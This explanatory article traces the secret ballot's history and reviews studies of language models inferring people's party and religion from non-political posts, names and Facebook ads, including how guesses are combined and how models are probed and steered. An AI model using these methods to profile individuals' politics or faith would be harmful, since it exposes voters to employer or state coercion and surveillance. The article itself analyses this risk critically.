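# Inferring people's politics with language models, and what it does to the secret ballot

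## What does a secret ballot keep secret?

Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to read and write prose from very large amounts of text. They can often guess which party someone favours from a sample of that person's writing, even when it is about something else. Political inference means working out people's political views from evidence that doesn't state them. People did this long before computers, using clues such as a person's accent, newspaper or church. A language model can cheaply infer the politics of anyone who has left enough text behind.

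Most democracies hold elections by secret ballot, so nobody can learn how a given person voted and no voter can prove how they voted. Legislatures adopted this rule because people with power over voters could see their votes and acted on what they saw. An inference about someone's politics may give an employer or an official some of the same knowledge without seeing the ballot. How much that matters depends on what secrecy was for and how much it ever covered.

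### Voting in the open

Before 1872, a voter in a British parliamentary election mounted a platform and announced his choice to an officer, who wrote it in a poll book, according to Spartacus Educational's *1872 Reform Act (Secret Ballot)*. Publishers often issued these lists of votes as books, and some local newspapers printed them. History of Parliament's *The Secret Ballot* (2022) reproduces an 1868 list from Bury St Edmunds, which let anyone look up a man's vote by street. It shows that George Abel of Northgate Street "plumped" for the candidate Edward Greene, meaning that he gave Greene one vote and left his second unused.

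Some of the pressure on voters was physical. At Hertford in 1832, thugs from outside the town attacked selected local voters, one of them half a dozen times. Much of the pressure was economic. According to The Gazette's *The Ballot Act 1872*, a man who voted against his landlord or employer risked losing his home and his job. Candidates also bought support with money and liquor. Worry about these practices grew after 1867, when Parliament gave the vote to skilled workers in the boroughs. Journal of Liberal History's *The Ballot Act receives the Royal Assent* records the fear that these new voters would be easy to bribe or intimidate.

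Americans mostly voted on paper by then, but the paper did little to hide their votes. Each party could print its own ballot, and *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) notes that the ballot's size and style revealed the voter's choice. An employer standing in the polling place could see which party's ballot a man was carrying.

*Mind How You Vote, Boys* (Cohn-Postar, 2020) describes how Staples, the overseer of the city road-building crew in Portland, Maine, followed his men to the polls in 1880. He shouted at them to "vote for your bread and butter" and promised to get even with anyone who crossed him. He then stood inside the room while each man selected a ballot, folded it and dropped it in the box. A bricklayer whispered to the poll workers that he would have chosen a different ballot if he could, but the whole crew voted as Staples demanded.

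The story survives because the losing side contested a congressional election and witnesses testified. The witnesses had partisan motives, but each side could call its own to rebut the other's, which makes their testimony better evidence than the newspapers of the day. Cohn-Postar (2021) judges in a later article, *Vote for your Bread and Butter*, that economic intimidation disrupted hundreds of elections. The official digest of contested cases for 1865–71 mentions it four times, while the digest for 1876–80 has dozens of examples. Some of that rise may reflect who was complaining. Southern Democrats had used economic threats widely against newly enfranchised Black voters in the 1860s and 1870s, but politicians began to treat the practice as a danger to democracy only when it reached white workingmen.

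### The Australian ballot

Ancient Greece and Rome had forms of secret voting, but the modern system dates from 1856, when the Australian colonies introduced it. Victoria passed its law in March of that year. The government supplied a ballot paper with every candidate's name on it. The voter marked the paper alone in a booth and put it in a box. Much of the protection came from making the papers identical, because an onlooker who watched a man drop his ballot in the box now learned only that he had voted.

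Britain followed with the Ballot Act, which received royal assent on 18 July 1872. Lord John Russell and John Stuart Mill had opposed secret voting because they thought public affairs should be open. The first election under the new rules took place four weeks later at Pontefract in Yorkshire. There were no allegations of bribery, and History of Parliament's *‘Watched with considerable curiosity’* (2013) quotes an observer who found the town so quiet that "it hardly seemed like an election". Secrecy was not the only reason for the calm, since the same reform abolished the rowdy public meetings at which candidates had been nominated.

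In the United States, Louisville adopted the Australian ballot in 1888 and Massachusetts adopted it statewide immediately afterward, according to American Heritage. Nearly every state had a secrecy law by 1892. By 1896, 92 percent of Americans voted in secret, and the holdouts were all southern states.

Economic threats then became much less effective. In 1906 a caller told Frank McCrary, a probation officer in Kansas City, to pledge his vote to the local Republican captain if he wanted to keep his job. McCrary reported the call to his supervisor and said he would resign unless city employees could vote as they pleased. The supervisor backed him. Cohn-Postar attributes the change partly to the ballot and partly to less close elections, a steadier economy, and employers' growing fear of bad press.

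Cohn-Postar's account of the 1896 presidential election bears more directly on political inference. Many large employers believed that the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, would ruin them, but in most states they could no longer watch their workers vote. They targeted what workers said about politics instead. Cohn-Postar judges this a less effective form of coercion, but it shows that when employers couldn't see the ballot, some used workers' speech as the next best evidence of their votes.

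### What the voter cannot prove

Ballot secrecy has two parts, and the first is that other people cannot learn how someone voted. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh et al., 2017) defines this as an election revealing nothing about any person's vote beyond what can be deduced from the announced results. Cryptographers test for this by comparing two hypothetical elections. In the first, Ann votes for X and Bob votes for Y. In the second, they swap votes and everyone else votes as before, so the totals are the same. The system passes if no observer can tell which election took place.

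The second half of ballot secrecy is that voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted, "even if they wish to do so", as Bernhard and colleagues put it. Specialists call this receipt-freeness. It can seem odd at first, because a receipt would reassure an honest voter that officials had counted her ballot properly.

But a receipt would also let a vote buyer check that he got the vote he paid for. Suppose a party agent offers a man ten dollars to vote for X. If the man can prove how he voted, the agent can wait for the proof before paying. Without proof, the man can take the money, vote for Y and swear that he voted for X. The agent can't tell whether he is lying, so he is paying only for a promise. *The Nation* wrote in 1888 that with secrecy "no bribed voter could or would be trusted to carry out his bargain", a line quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Cracking the Bedrock of Democracy*,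 a polemic about union elections.

Threats fail for the same reason. Staples could see how his crew voted, so he could threaten to fire anyone who voted the wrong way. If they vote behind a curtain on identical papers, he can't tell whom to fire. Each man has deniability, because he can claim any vote he likes and no one can show that he is lying. Whether a good guess could partly substitute for proof is a separate and harder question.

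Some kinds of coercion work even if the coercer never learns how the person voted. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) describes three that cryptographers identified in 2005. A coercer can stop someone from voting, take over their voting credentials, or make them vote at random, which on average deprives their preferred candidate of a vote. A system is coercion-resistant if it also withstands these methods, so that the voter can appear to obey while voting as she wishes. Few real elections fully meet that standard. Postal and internet voting don't meet even the older standard, because a husband or a foreman can stand over the voter while she fills in the form.

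Secret voting entered international law in the mid-twentieth century. Article 21 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) calls for elections "by secret vote or by equivalent free voting procedures". Article 25 of the UN's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty that binds the states that join it, requires elections "by secret ballot, guaranteeing the free expression of the will of the electors".

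The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996) interprets the second text. Under it, states should protect voters from being forced to reveal "how they intend to vote or how they voted", so the protection begins before election day. The committee treats any waiver of these rights as incompatible with the treaty. The Staples example shows the need for this rule, because if a worker could give up secrecy, his boss would tell him to.

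### What the ballot never hid

The protection is strong but narrow. It covers the marks on the paper, and a good deal of political life happens elsewhere.

A secret ballot doesn't hide whether someone voted. Officials have to record who has voted, if only to stop people voting twice, and in the United States those records are largely public. Campaigns buy them as part of voter files, which often include a commercial estimate of each person's party. Bernhard and colleagues point out that where voting is voluntary and these records are public, a coercer can order someone to stay at home and then check whether they voted. *Economic Intimidation in Contemporary Elections* (2016) describes two other practices that didn't require anyone to see a ballot. Employers in Romania reportedly used a cruder method, seizing workers' identity cards during a 2012 referendum to keep them from voting. In Ukraine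 in 2004, agricultural employers reportedly asked workers to sign statements saying whom they intended to vote for.

Donations can also reveal a person's politics. American federal campaigns must report the names of people who give them more than $200, and anyone can search the filings. In many US states, voters choose a party when they register, often because only registered members may vote in its primary, and the register shows their choice. People who put up yard signs show their neighbors whom they support.

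Even the published count reveals something about how each person voted, because any given voter is more likely to have backed the candidate who got more votes. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which every voter in a district chooses X. An outsider then knows exactly how each of them voted, yet the system still satisfies the usual definition of privacy. Those voters can no longer plausibly deny how they voted, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

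A cautious person can avoid some ways of revealing her politics by giving no money to campaigns, putting up no sign and registering with no party, though in some states voters who don't register with a party can't vote in party primaries. Political inference is harder to avoid, because the evidence may be something she never thought of as political, such as a restaurant review or a message to a colleague.

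### Leaning, intention, report and ballot

Claims that a computer can tell "how people vote" usually confuse four things. An imaginary nurse agrees with the Democrats on most issues, so her political leaning, meaning the party or side whose views she mostly shares, is Democratic. In September she expects to choose the Republican candidate for governor because she dislikes the Democrat, and this is her vote intention. In the booth she changes her mind and leaves the race blank, and this is the ballot she casts. A week later she tells a pollster, partly out of embarrassment, that she voted for the winner, and this is her reported vote.

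For most people, political leaning, voting intention, reported vote and actual ballot usually agree, so they are easy to confuse. Researchers can ask about leaning and intention, and they can look up party registration as a rough stand-in for leaning. The reported vote is a survey answer, and people sometimes misremember how they voted or are not fully truthful about it. Secrecy covers only the actual ballot, so researchers normally cannot check it. The meaning of a study's accuracy figure for political inference depends on which of the four the researchers used as the right answer.

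The accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 80 are Democrats and 20 are Republicans. The base rate of Democrats, meaning their share of the group, is 80 percent. A program that labels everyone a Democrat, without reading anything they wrote, is right 80 percent of the time. But it finds none of the Republicans, which is a serious failing if the employer is looking for them.

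Researchers often report macro F1 to guard against this. It is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a classifier handles each class and then averages over the classes, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. For each class the calculation uses two quantities. Precision is the share of the program's guesses for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's real members that the program finds. The F1 score combines them:

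F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The lazy program has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for Democrats, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 for Republicans is 0. Its macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.44.

A program that does read what people wrote might correctly label 70 of the 80 Democrats and 15 of the 20 Republicans. Its F1 would be 0.90 for Democrats and 0.67 for Republicans, giving a macro F1 of 0.78. Its accuracy would be 85 percent, only five points higher than labelling everyone a Democrat. With two classes of equal size, random guessing would score about 0.5 on both accuracy and macro F1.

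The better program still makes mistakes that matter to the people concerned. It labels 25 employees as Republicans, and 10 of them are Democrats.

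## How well can a language model tell a person's party from ordinary writing?

The most direct test so far covered about 5,500 Americans who posted on a debating website or Reddit. A 2024 model classified them as Democrats or Republicans using only what they wrote outside the political sections. Its macro F1 was 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Both figures probably overstate how well the model would do on the general public, because these people cared more about politics than most and some of their writing outside the political sections was still political.

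### From Likes to language models

Computers could infer people's politics well before chatbots existed. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed this with Facebook Likes, the clicks users make to show approval of a page, a band or a brand. The sample was 58,466 American volunteers with an average of 170 Likes each. A program reduced the 55,814 different Likes to 100 numbers per person, which captured the Likes that tended to go together. A logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and adds up the results, then predicted the person's traits. For politics, the study used the 9,752 volunteers whose profiles gave their political views.

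The model distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85. This means that if someone picks one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model has an 85 percent chance of giving the Democrat the more Democratic score. It doesn't mean that the model labelled 85 percent of people correctly. Labelling one person alone is harder, because there is nobody to compare them with. The paper also uses its labels a little loosely, describing them as liberal and conservative in the methods but as Democrat and Republican in the results.

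Few Likes revealed a user's traits on their own. Fewer than 5 percent of the users whom the researchers labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to rely on popular pages that one group liked slightly more often. Users who liked Hello Kitty, for example, were somewhat more likely to be Democrats.

Weak clues like this can together be strong evidence, because their odds multiply. If Democrats are 1.5 times as likely as Republicans to like a certain page, then in an evenly divided population the odds that someone who likes it is a Democrat are 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. For someone who likes five such pages, the odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, or 88 percent. This assumes that the clues are independent within each party. Real clues overlap, since people who like one country singer tend to like another, so each new one adds less. Kosinski and colleagues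 saw these diminishing returns when they predicted gender, age and personality from growing numbers of Likes.

Their method needed thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that a language model can skip that step. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Politics was not among them, so the study supports claims about political inference only by analogy.

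GPT-4, the best of the nine models, got 85.5 percent of the traits right on its first guess. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent). In one example, a commuter complains of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly places them in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. After a commercial tool removed the place names and other identifying details it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55 percent of locations right, down from 86 percent.

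The researchers labeled the traits themselves by reading the same profiles, and they scored GPT-4 only on the traits they were fairly sure of. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about traits that such a reader could find. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user's comments reveal a trait.

### Debaters and Reddit users

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding test for party in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. Their first group was 3,511 users of Debate.org, a website where two users argued for and against a proposition. All had declared a party on their profiles, 1,776 as Republicans and 1,735 as Democrats. They wrote 22,265 arguments between 2007 and 2018. The user who started a debate filed it under one of 23 topics, and the researchers counted every topic except "Politics" as general.

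Reddit users don't declare a party, so Lee and colleagues inferred it from where people posted. In September 2024, seven weeks before a presidential election, they collected comments from two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They dropped people whose comments drew more downvotes than upvotes on average and sampled 1,000 of the rest from each forum. They then gathered up to 100 of each person's recent comments from across Reddit, removed those posted in the two partisan forums, and combined the person's comments in each remaining forum into a single text. After they removed very short and very long comments, 1,992 users remained.

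To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the partisan forums and guessed each commenter's side. Their majority verdict matched the label 92 percent of the time. This confirms that people who win upvotes in r/Conservative usually sound conservative, but it doesn't show how they register or vote.

The test used GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta that anyone can download and run. The researchers trained neither model for the task. For each text, they prompted the model to choose whether the writer's position was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, with no third option, and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

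On single texts, the models did only somewhat better than chance. With political texts included, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. On non-political texts alone, GPT-4o scored 0.619 and 0.606.

GPT-4o's score rose with its confidence rating, from about 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) at the lowest ratings to above 0.8 at the highest. A snooper with many texts by one person can therefore tell which guesses to trust.

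### From several guesses to one

Lee and colleagues tried three rules for combining the guesses about a person's texts into a single guess about the person. Majority vote picks the party that the model guessed most often. The confidence-weighted average divides the sum of the confidence ratings for the Republican guesses by the sum of all the ratings, so more confident guesses count for more. A result above 0.5 means Republican and one below 0.5 means Democrat. The maximum-confidence rule takes a majority vote among only the texts with that person's highest confidence rating.

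Take an invented user with five texts:

| Text | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a homeschooling forum | Republican | 5 |
| Praise for a Taylor Swift concert | Democrat | 4 |
| A question about charging an electric car | Democrat | 4 |
| A bread recipe | Republican | 1 |
| A complaint about a football trade | Republican | 1 |

Majority vote classifies her as a Republican, by three texts to two. The weighted average classifies her as a Democrat, because the Republican guesses have ratings of 5, 1 and 1, which add up to 7 out of a total of 15, or 0.47. The maximum-confidence rule uses only the homeschooling post, so it classifies her as a Republican. If the model had given that post a 3, the maximum-confidence rule would have used the concert and the car instead and classified her as a Democrat. Majority vote would still have classified her as a Republican, because it counts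 the bread recipe and the football trade as much as the other texts.

In the real data, the maximum-confidence rule did best in 10 of 12 comparisons. GPT-4o's scores under it were much higher than its scores on single texts:

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, non-political | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| One person, non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One person, political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

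Single texts from Reddit were slightly less revealing than those from Debate.org, but each Reddit user had far more of them, with an average of 21 non-political texts against about five. The amount of text seems to matter a great deal. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o's score for Reddit users fell from 0.799 to 0.689 when it was tested on a fifth of the data at a time, probably because the researchers divided the texts rather than the people, which would have left each person with about four texts.

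More text helps less than it would if the model's errors were independent. If they were, and each guess were right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over 21 texts would be right about 83 percent of the time. In a later check on half the Reddit users, GPT-4o scored 0.578 on single non-political texts and only 0.613 after a majority vote. Perhaps the model tends to guess the same party when a text contains no clue, so that the uninformative texts all count toward that party. The maximum-confidence rule, which discards most of those texts, raised the score to 0.722.

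That rule kept an average of only 2.4 of each Reddit user's 21 non-political texts. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) also found that a few posts were especially revealing, though they inferred age and sex, not politics, from the long comment histories of 208 Reddit users. Their system, which used GPT-4o, cited the posts behind each inference, typically about 3 percent of a person's history. With only those posts, the model recovered the trait 51.9 percent of the time, against 7.5 percent with the same number of random posts. The system succeeded 84.6 percent of the time with the full history, so the remaining posts evidently helped too.

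### Is a language model better than a trained classifier?

Lee and colleagues also tested older methods, which learn from labelled examples. They trained ten combinations of text representation and classifier on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest. On single non-political texts from Debate.org, the best combination, a logistic regression that used word frequencies, scored 0.612 and GPT-4o scored 0.619, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Reddit, the best trained classifier scored 0.579 and GPT-4o scored 0.606.

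The tie on Debate.org may overstate how well the trained classifier, a logistic regression, works, because a few people wrote a great many arguments and it could learn their habits. When the researchers capped everyone at ten arguments, the classifier's score fell to 0.577 and GPT-4o's rose to 0.628.

GPT-4o's lead looked larger when predictions were combined for each person, but part of that lead came from how they were combined. The researchers used confidence ratings for the language models but only majority voting for the trained classifiers, which they said produced no confidence scores. But a logistic regression produces a probability, which could have served the same purpose. When both used majority voting on Reddit, GPT-4o scored 0.642 and the best trained classifier scored 0.619. With confidence ratings, GPT-4o scored 0.693.

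GPT-4o was only modestly more accurate than the older methods. The larger change is that a snooper now needs only a short prompt, rather than thousands of texts by people whose party is already known and someone who can train a classifier on them.

### Revealing topics and revealing words

Some topics revealed a person's party much more than others. When GPT-4o judged Debate.org users by their arguments about religion, it scored 0.742, almost as high as the 0.750 it scored on their arguments about politics. It scored 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health. Sports, music, fashion and movies revealed less. Mostly the same topics were revealing for both models, with a correlation between their scores of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

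The revealing topics tended to be close to politics. On Debate.org, a topic tended to be more revealing if its language resembled that of political debates (a correlation of 0.57) and if it drew the same users as those debates (0.63). The two explanations are hard to separate because people who argue about politics use political language on other subjects too.

Lee and colleagues then looked for words associated with confident guesses. For each word in a topic, they averaged GPT-4o's confidence over the texts containing it. "Penny", "foods", "space" and "car" scored low. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" scored high, as expected, but so did "Tesla" in the forums about cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music.

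Some of these words help because one party uses them disproportionately often, as Democrats in the Reddit sample did with "Taylor Swift", "EV" and "Rivian" (an electric-car maker). But both parties used many of the high-confidence words about equally, including "abortion" in health debates and "minimum wage" in economic ones.

A program that only counts words can't use a word to tell two parties apart if both use it equally often. A language model also uses the surrounding words. Suppose one person writes that a higher minimum wage would let a cleaner pay her rent, and another writes that it would make a café owner cut shifts. Both mention a higher minimum wage, but most readers would guess that they support different parties. This may be why language models can infer party from text when word counts can't, though the evidence is indirect. The averages show which words accompany confident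 guesses, but showing that those words caused the guesses would have required deleting them and running the test again.

Writers can't easily predict which remarks will reveal their party to a model. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer about the writer of a short text, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

### How much politics was left in the text?

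Words like "tax" and "abortion" raise doubt about the headline result. Lee and colleagues sorted texts by where people posted them, so a political argument in a non-political place counted as non-political. The sorting was especially rough on Reddit, because GPT-4o assigned each forum a topic based on its own description. The "general" forums included FOXNEWS, which GPT-4o filed under news, and MarchAgainstNazis, which it filed under society.

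Even forums that aren't about politics contain plenty of it. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimated that about 13 percent of all Reddit comments are political. Nearly half of the political content was in forums where less than a quarter of content is political.

To address the objection, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the people to recognise political texts, then used it to remove such texts from the other half's non-political writing. GPT-4o's score for identifying people's party fell from 0.685 to 0.670 on Debate.org and from 0.799 to 0.722 on Reddit. The Reddit drop is about a quarter of the model's advantage over random guessing, though some of it may come from testing on only half the people.

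The Reddit filter was also weak at recognising political texts. Its macro F1 was 0.673, against 0.800 for the Debate.org filter, so it probably left in a good deal of politics. A better filter might have lowered the Reddit score further. The Debate.org score is lower, but it is stronger evidence that a model can infer party from writing about subjects other than politics.

On the filtered Reddit data, the small Llama model scored higher than GPT-4o (0.745 versus 0.722), although it had done worse on single texts. This reversal is a reason not to read too much into small differences.

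Models have a much easier task when people state political views. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) tested a larger Llama model on pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, which the model told apart with 98 percent accuracy. It was 84.5 percent accurate on statements drawn from a Pew Research survey of Harris and Trump supporters. Ordinary writing is harder to classify because it contains few partisan opinions.

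### A partisan direction inside the model

The answers that Lee and colleagues collected may not reflect everything a model picks up from a text. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied the same Llama model as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly for the author's party, the model was right 64.4 percent of the time. Tam then examined its activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Each of this model's 32 layers of computation produces 4,096 numbers for every piece of a text.

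At each layer, Tam trained a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict the author's party from the model's activations. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and tweets that look more Republican lie further along it. In the earliest layers the probe did little better than chance, with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.70. The AUC passed 0.92 by layer 14 and reached 0.945 in later layers. The activations evidently contained much more information about party than the model's answers showed.

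The gap is smaller than it looks, because an AUC of 0.945 is not an accuracy of 94.5 percent. Tam reports that at layer 18 the average Republican tweet and the average Democratic tweet lay 1.94 standard deviations apart. If each party's tweets followed a bell curve of the same width, the best dividing line would classify about 83 percent of tweets correctly, so it is fairer to compare the model's 64 percent with an estimated 83 percent for the probe. Unlike the model, the probe also had labelled examples to learn from. Since the average member wrote hundreds of tweets, a probe could partly learn to recognise individual politicians.

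Tam also changed the model's activations. When Tam pushed them in the Democratic direction, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle as the best places to move to. When Tam pushed them the other way, it listed Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Its answers about which car to buy and how to power a home did not shift in this way. This fits what Lee and colleagues found. The model has learned to associate party with some everyday subjects, but not all.

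These tweets were by professional politicians, and most were presumably about politics, so the probe's score is weak evidence of how well it would do with restaurant reviews. Tam also studied only one small model. Still, the result suggests that someone with labelled examples and access to a model's internals could identify a writer's party more accurately than someone who just asks the model. Commercial models such as GPT-4o don't offer that access, but Llama does, because anyone can download it.

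### People the test left out

Lee and colleagues' sample had no independents, and the prompt didn't let the models answer that someone belonged to neither party. Suppose a group has 30 Democrats, 30 Republicans and 40 people who are neither. With that prompt, a model that gets 80 percent of the partisans right would label 48 people correctly, but it would also assign a party to all 40 people who belong to neither. The prompt in *Polarization by Default* (2026) lets the model choose "center" or "unknown" and includes an instruction not to guess without enough evidence. Lee and colleagues' scores don't measure how well a model would use those options.

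The sample was also split almost evenly between the parties, unlike most workplaces and neighborhoods. In a lopsided group, such as the imaginary company with 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, the model would be wrong more often when it guessed that someone belonged to the smaller party.

A bigger problem is that the people in the sample were politically engaged. The Debate.org users argued with strangers for fun and put their party on their profiles. The Reddit users commented in partisan forums and won approval there. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such people are more willing than average to signal their politics, and that the results may not apply to everyone else.

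There is little evidence on how well language models can identify the politics of people who are less vocal about them. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), only about 14 percent of users wrote in overtly partisan vocabulary, but a language model gave every user an ideology score based on subtler signals. Where the researchers could compare those scores with two older methods, one based on partisan phrases and the other on mentions of politicians, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09. The model and the older methods plainly weren't measuring the same thing, but none is reliable enough to show which was wrong. The fact that the model gave less vocal people a score is not evidence that the score is accurate.

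All of this concerns English-speaking Americans in a two-party system. Placing a Dutch or Brazilian writer among a dozen parties might be harder, and the cues would certainly differ.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the party test on 2026 models yet. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems, including GPT-6.1-Sol, on whether the messages an AI assistant writes for its user let the recipient infer something private. The ten private traits it tested cover health, religion and money, but not politics.

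*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) simulated users who revealed a political identity over seven turns of conversation, then asked the assistant to place each user on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated the users' statements as signs of a political identity. But these users had stated their views, so the study didn't test inference from ordinary writing.

Two findings suggest that newer models would infer party more accurately. In Staab and colleagues' test of traits other than party, accuracy rose from 51 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66 percent for the largest, and to 85.5 percent for GPT-4. Using a probe, Tam also found information about party that a small model did not use in its answers, and a stronger model might use more of it.

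It is hard to say how much better models will get, because the text itself limits what they can infer. The two models Lee and colleagues used differed greatly in size but did well and badly on largely the same topics, which suggests that some writing contains little evidence of party for any model to find. Improvement may come mostly on subjects like health and religion, where GPT-4o missed some of the cues in the text.

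## What do religion, advertisements and chatbot histories add?

People who never comment online still leave clues to their beliefs in their names on electoral rolls, the ads Facebook chooses for them, and the notes a chatbot may keep on what they ask. Researchers have tried language models on each of these, but the evidence is thinner than for Reddit comments. Tests of inferring religion rely almost entirely on names. Ads revealed very little about party. Chat histories look more revealing, but the studies of them are either small or don't directly measure the model's guesses.

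### Religion

Lebanon divides its parliamentary seats among religious communities, and its voter rolls record each person's sect. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, used those rolls to test six models on 500 voters from each of seven sects. Dasanaike gave the models each voter's name and location and asked them to choose a sect.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, identified the right sect 64.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 54.5 percent of the time. Random guessing among the seven sects would be right about 14 percent of the time. The models probably hadn't memorised the answers, because the Lebanese roll isn't available online.

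Gemini did far better on some sects than on others. It identified 97 percent of the Armenian Orthodox voters, 86 percent of the Shia, 77 percent of both the Maronites and the Sunni, and 55 percent of the Druze. It identified only 45 percent of the Roman Orthodox and 12 percent of the Roman Catholics, the latter slightly worse than chance. Armenian names look unlike the others, and Shia names often include Hussein or Ali. Roman Catholics may share too many names with other Christians for a model to tell them apart. Gemini would probably be better at telling Christians from Muslims than one church from another.

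These figures measure recall rather than precision, and the sample had equal numbers from each sect. In a real town, a larger share of Gemini's labels for a rare sect would be wrong.

Dasanaike also tested Gemini on 500 names from Indian voter rolls. Its estimates of the Hindu and Muslim shares came within half a percentage point of the census. This is weak evidence that it classified individuals correctly, because errors can cancel out. If a model labels ten Hindus as Muslims and ten Muslims as Hindus, its totals are still correct even though it has mislabelled 20 people.

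Names reveal a group only where naming customs set it apart, and this can vary widely within one country. Dasanaike found that Gemini identified 97 percent of landowners from the Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged communities) in Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste. It identified 48 percent of Scheduled Caste village heads in Rajasthan, where surnames often don't.

Guessing religion from names is older than these models. In *It's All in the Name*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020) trained classifiers on the letter patterns in South Asian names and improved them by adding the name of a parent or spouse. Kosinski and colleagues' 2013 study of Facebook Likes also included a model trained to predict religion.

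It is much less clear whether a language model can infer religion from ordinary writing, because published tests are hard to find. *InferPriv* comes closest because it includes religion among its private traits, but it covers messages that an AI assistant drafts for its user. Lee and colleagues found that arguments about religion were good evidence of party, but this doesn't show that a model can infer religion. A model might infer that someone who quotes scripture votes Republican but be unable to infer whether she is Baptist or Catholic.

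Comparable accuracy figures also seem to be missing for Jews, Buddhists and people with no religion. Members of small faiths may be especially hard to identify. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models wrote descriptions of invented people and tended to make them Christian or unaffiliated. If models favor the same groups when they guess real people's religion, they will miss members of other faiths most often.

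### Advertisements on Facebook

Facebook chooses which ads to show each user partly from what it has learned about them. In 2022 its owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by political beliefs or religious practices. Facebook's software can still show an ad more often to the kinds of people who respond to it, so the ads a person sees may reflect their politics. Someone who could see those ads might infer the person's politics from them. A browser extension such as a coupon finder could collect the ads, because it already has permission to read web pages.

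Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested this with data from the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project whose volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads Facebook showed them. The volunteers also gave their party preference in a questionnaire. After filtering, the data covered about 435,000 ad views by 891 people between 2021 and 2023.

The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, in three steps:

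1. The model turned each ad's pictures and text into a caption, with labels for its tone, product category and brands.
2. It read the descriptions from one browsing session of 3 to 50 ads, guessed six traits of the user and wrote a short explanation.
3. It read the explanations from all of that user's sessions and guessed the traits again.

The model had no access to the user's posts, clicks or browsing history. But some of the ads were political, so the test didn't measure only what shopping reveals.

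The model had five options for a user's party: Labor, the Liberal–National Coalition, the Greens, none and other. It was right 35.1 percent of the time from a single session and 39.9 percent of the time from a user's full history. Accuracy from the full history rose to 41.6 percent when the prompt included some background on Australia.

Chen and colleagues compare these results with the 20 percent that random guessing would achieve. But 37.2 percent of the volunteers preferred Labor, so a program that always answered "Labor" would have done almost as well as the model. The first two rows below follow from the volunteers' stated preferences, and the others are the study's results for full histories.

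| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random among five options | 20.0% | about 0.17 |
| Always answer "Labor" | 37.2% | about 0.11 |
| Gemini | 39.9% | 0.24 |
| Gemini with background on Australia | 41.6% | 0.26 |

Gemini's higher macro F1 shows that the ads contained some political signal, because the model correctly identified supporters of more than one party. It was still wrong about most people.

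Another of the study's baselines makes the model look better than it was. This baseline assigns everyone the most common preference in national data, and it was right about only 3.1 percent of the volunteers. Exactly that share, 28 of 891, preferred the Coalition, so the baseline evidently predicted "Coalition" for everyone. Nearly three quarters of the volunteers preferred Labor or the Greens, so beating this baseline mostly shows that the volunteers were unlike other Australians.

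Six people also tried the task on 100 of the sessions and averaged 25 percent on party, while six models scored between 25 and 32 percent. With only 100 sessions, a seven-point gap could easily be chance. The researchers chose sessions that matched the make-up of the whole sample, so always answering "Labor" would have beaten the people and all six models. The comparison was also uneven because the people looked at the ads themselves, while the models read prepared descriptions.

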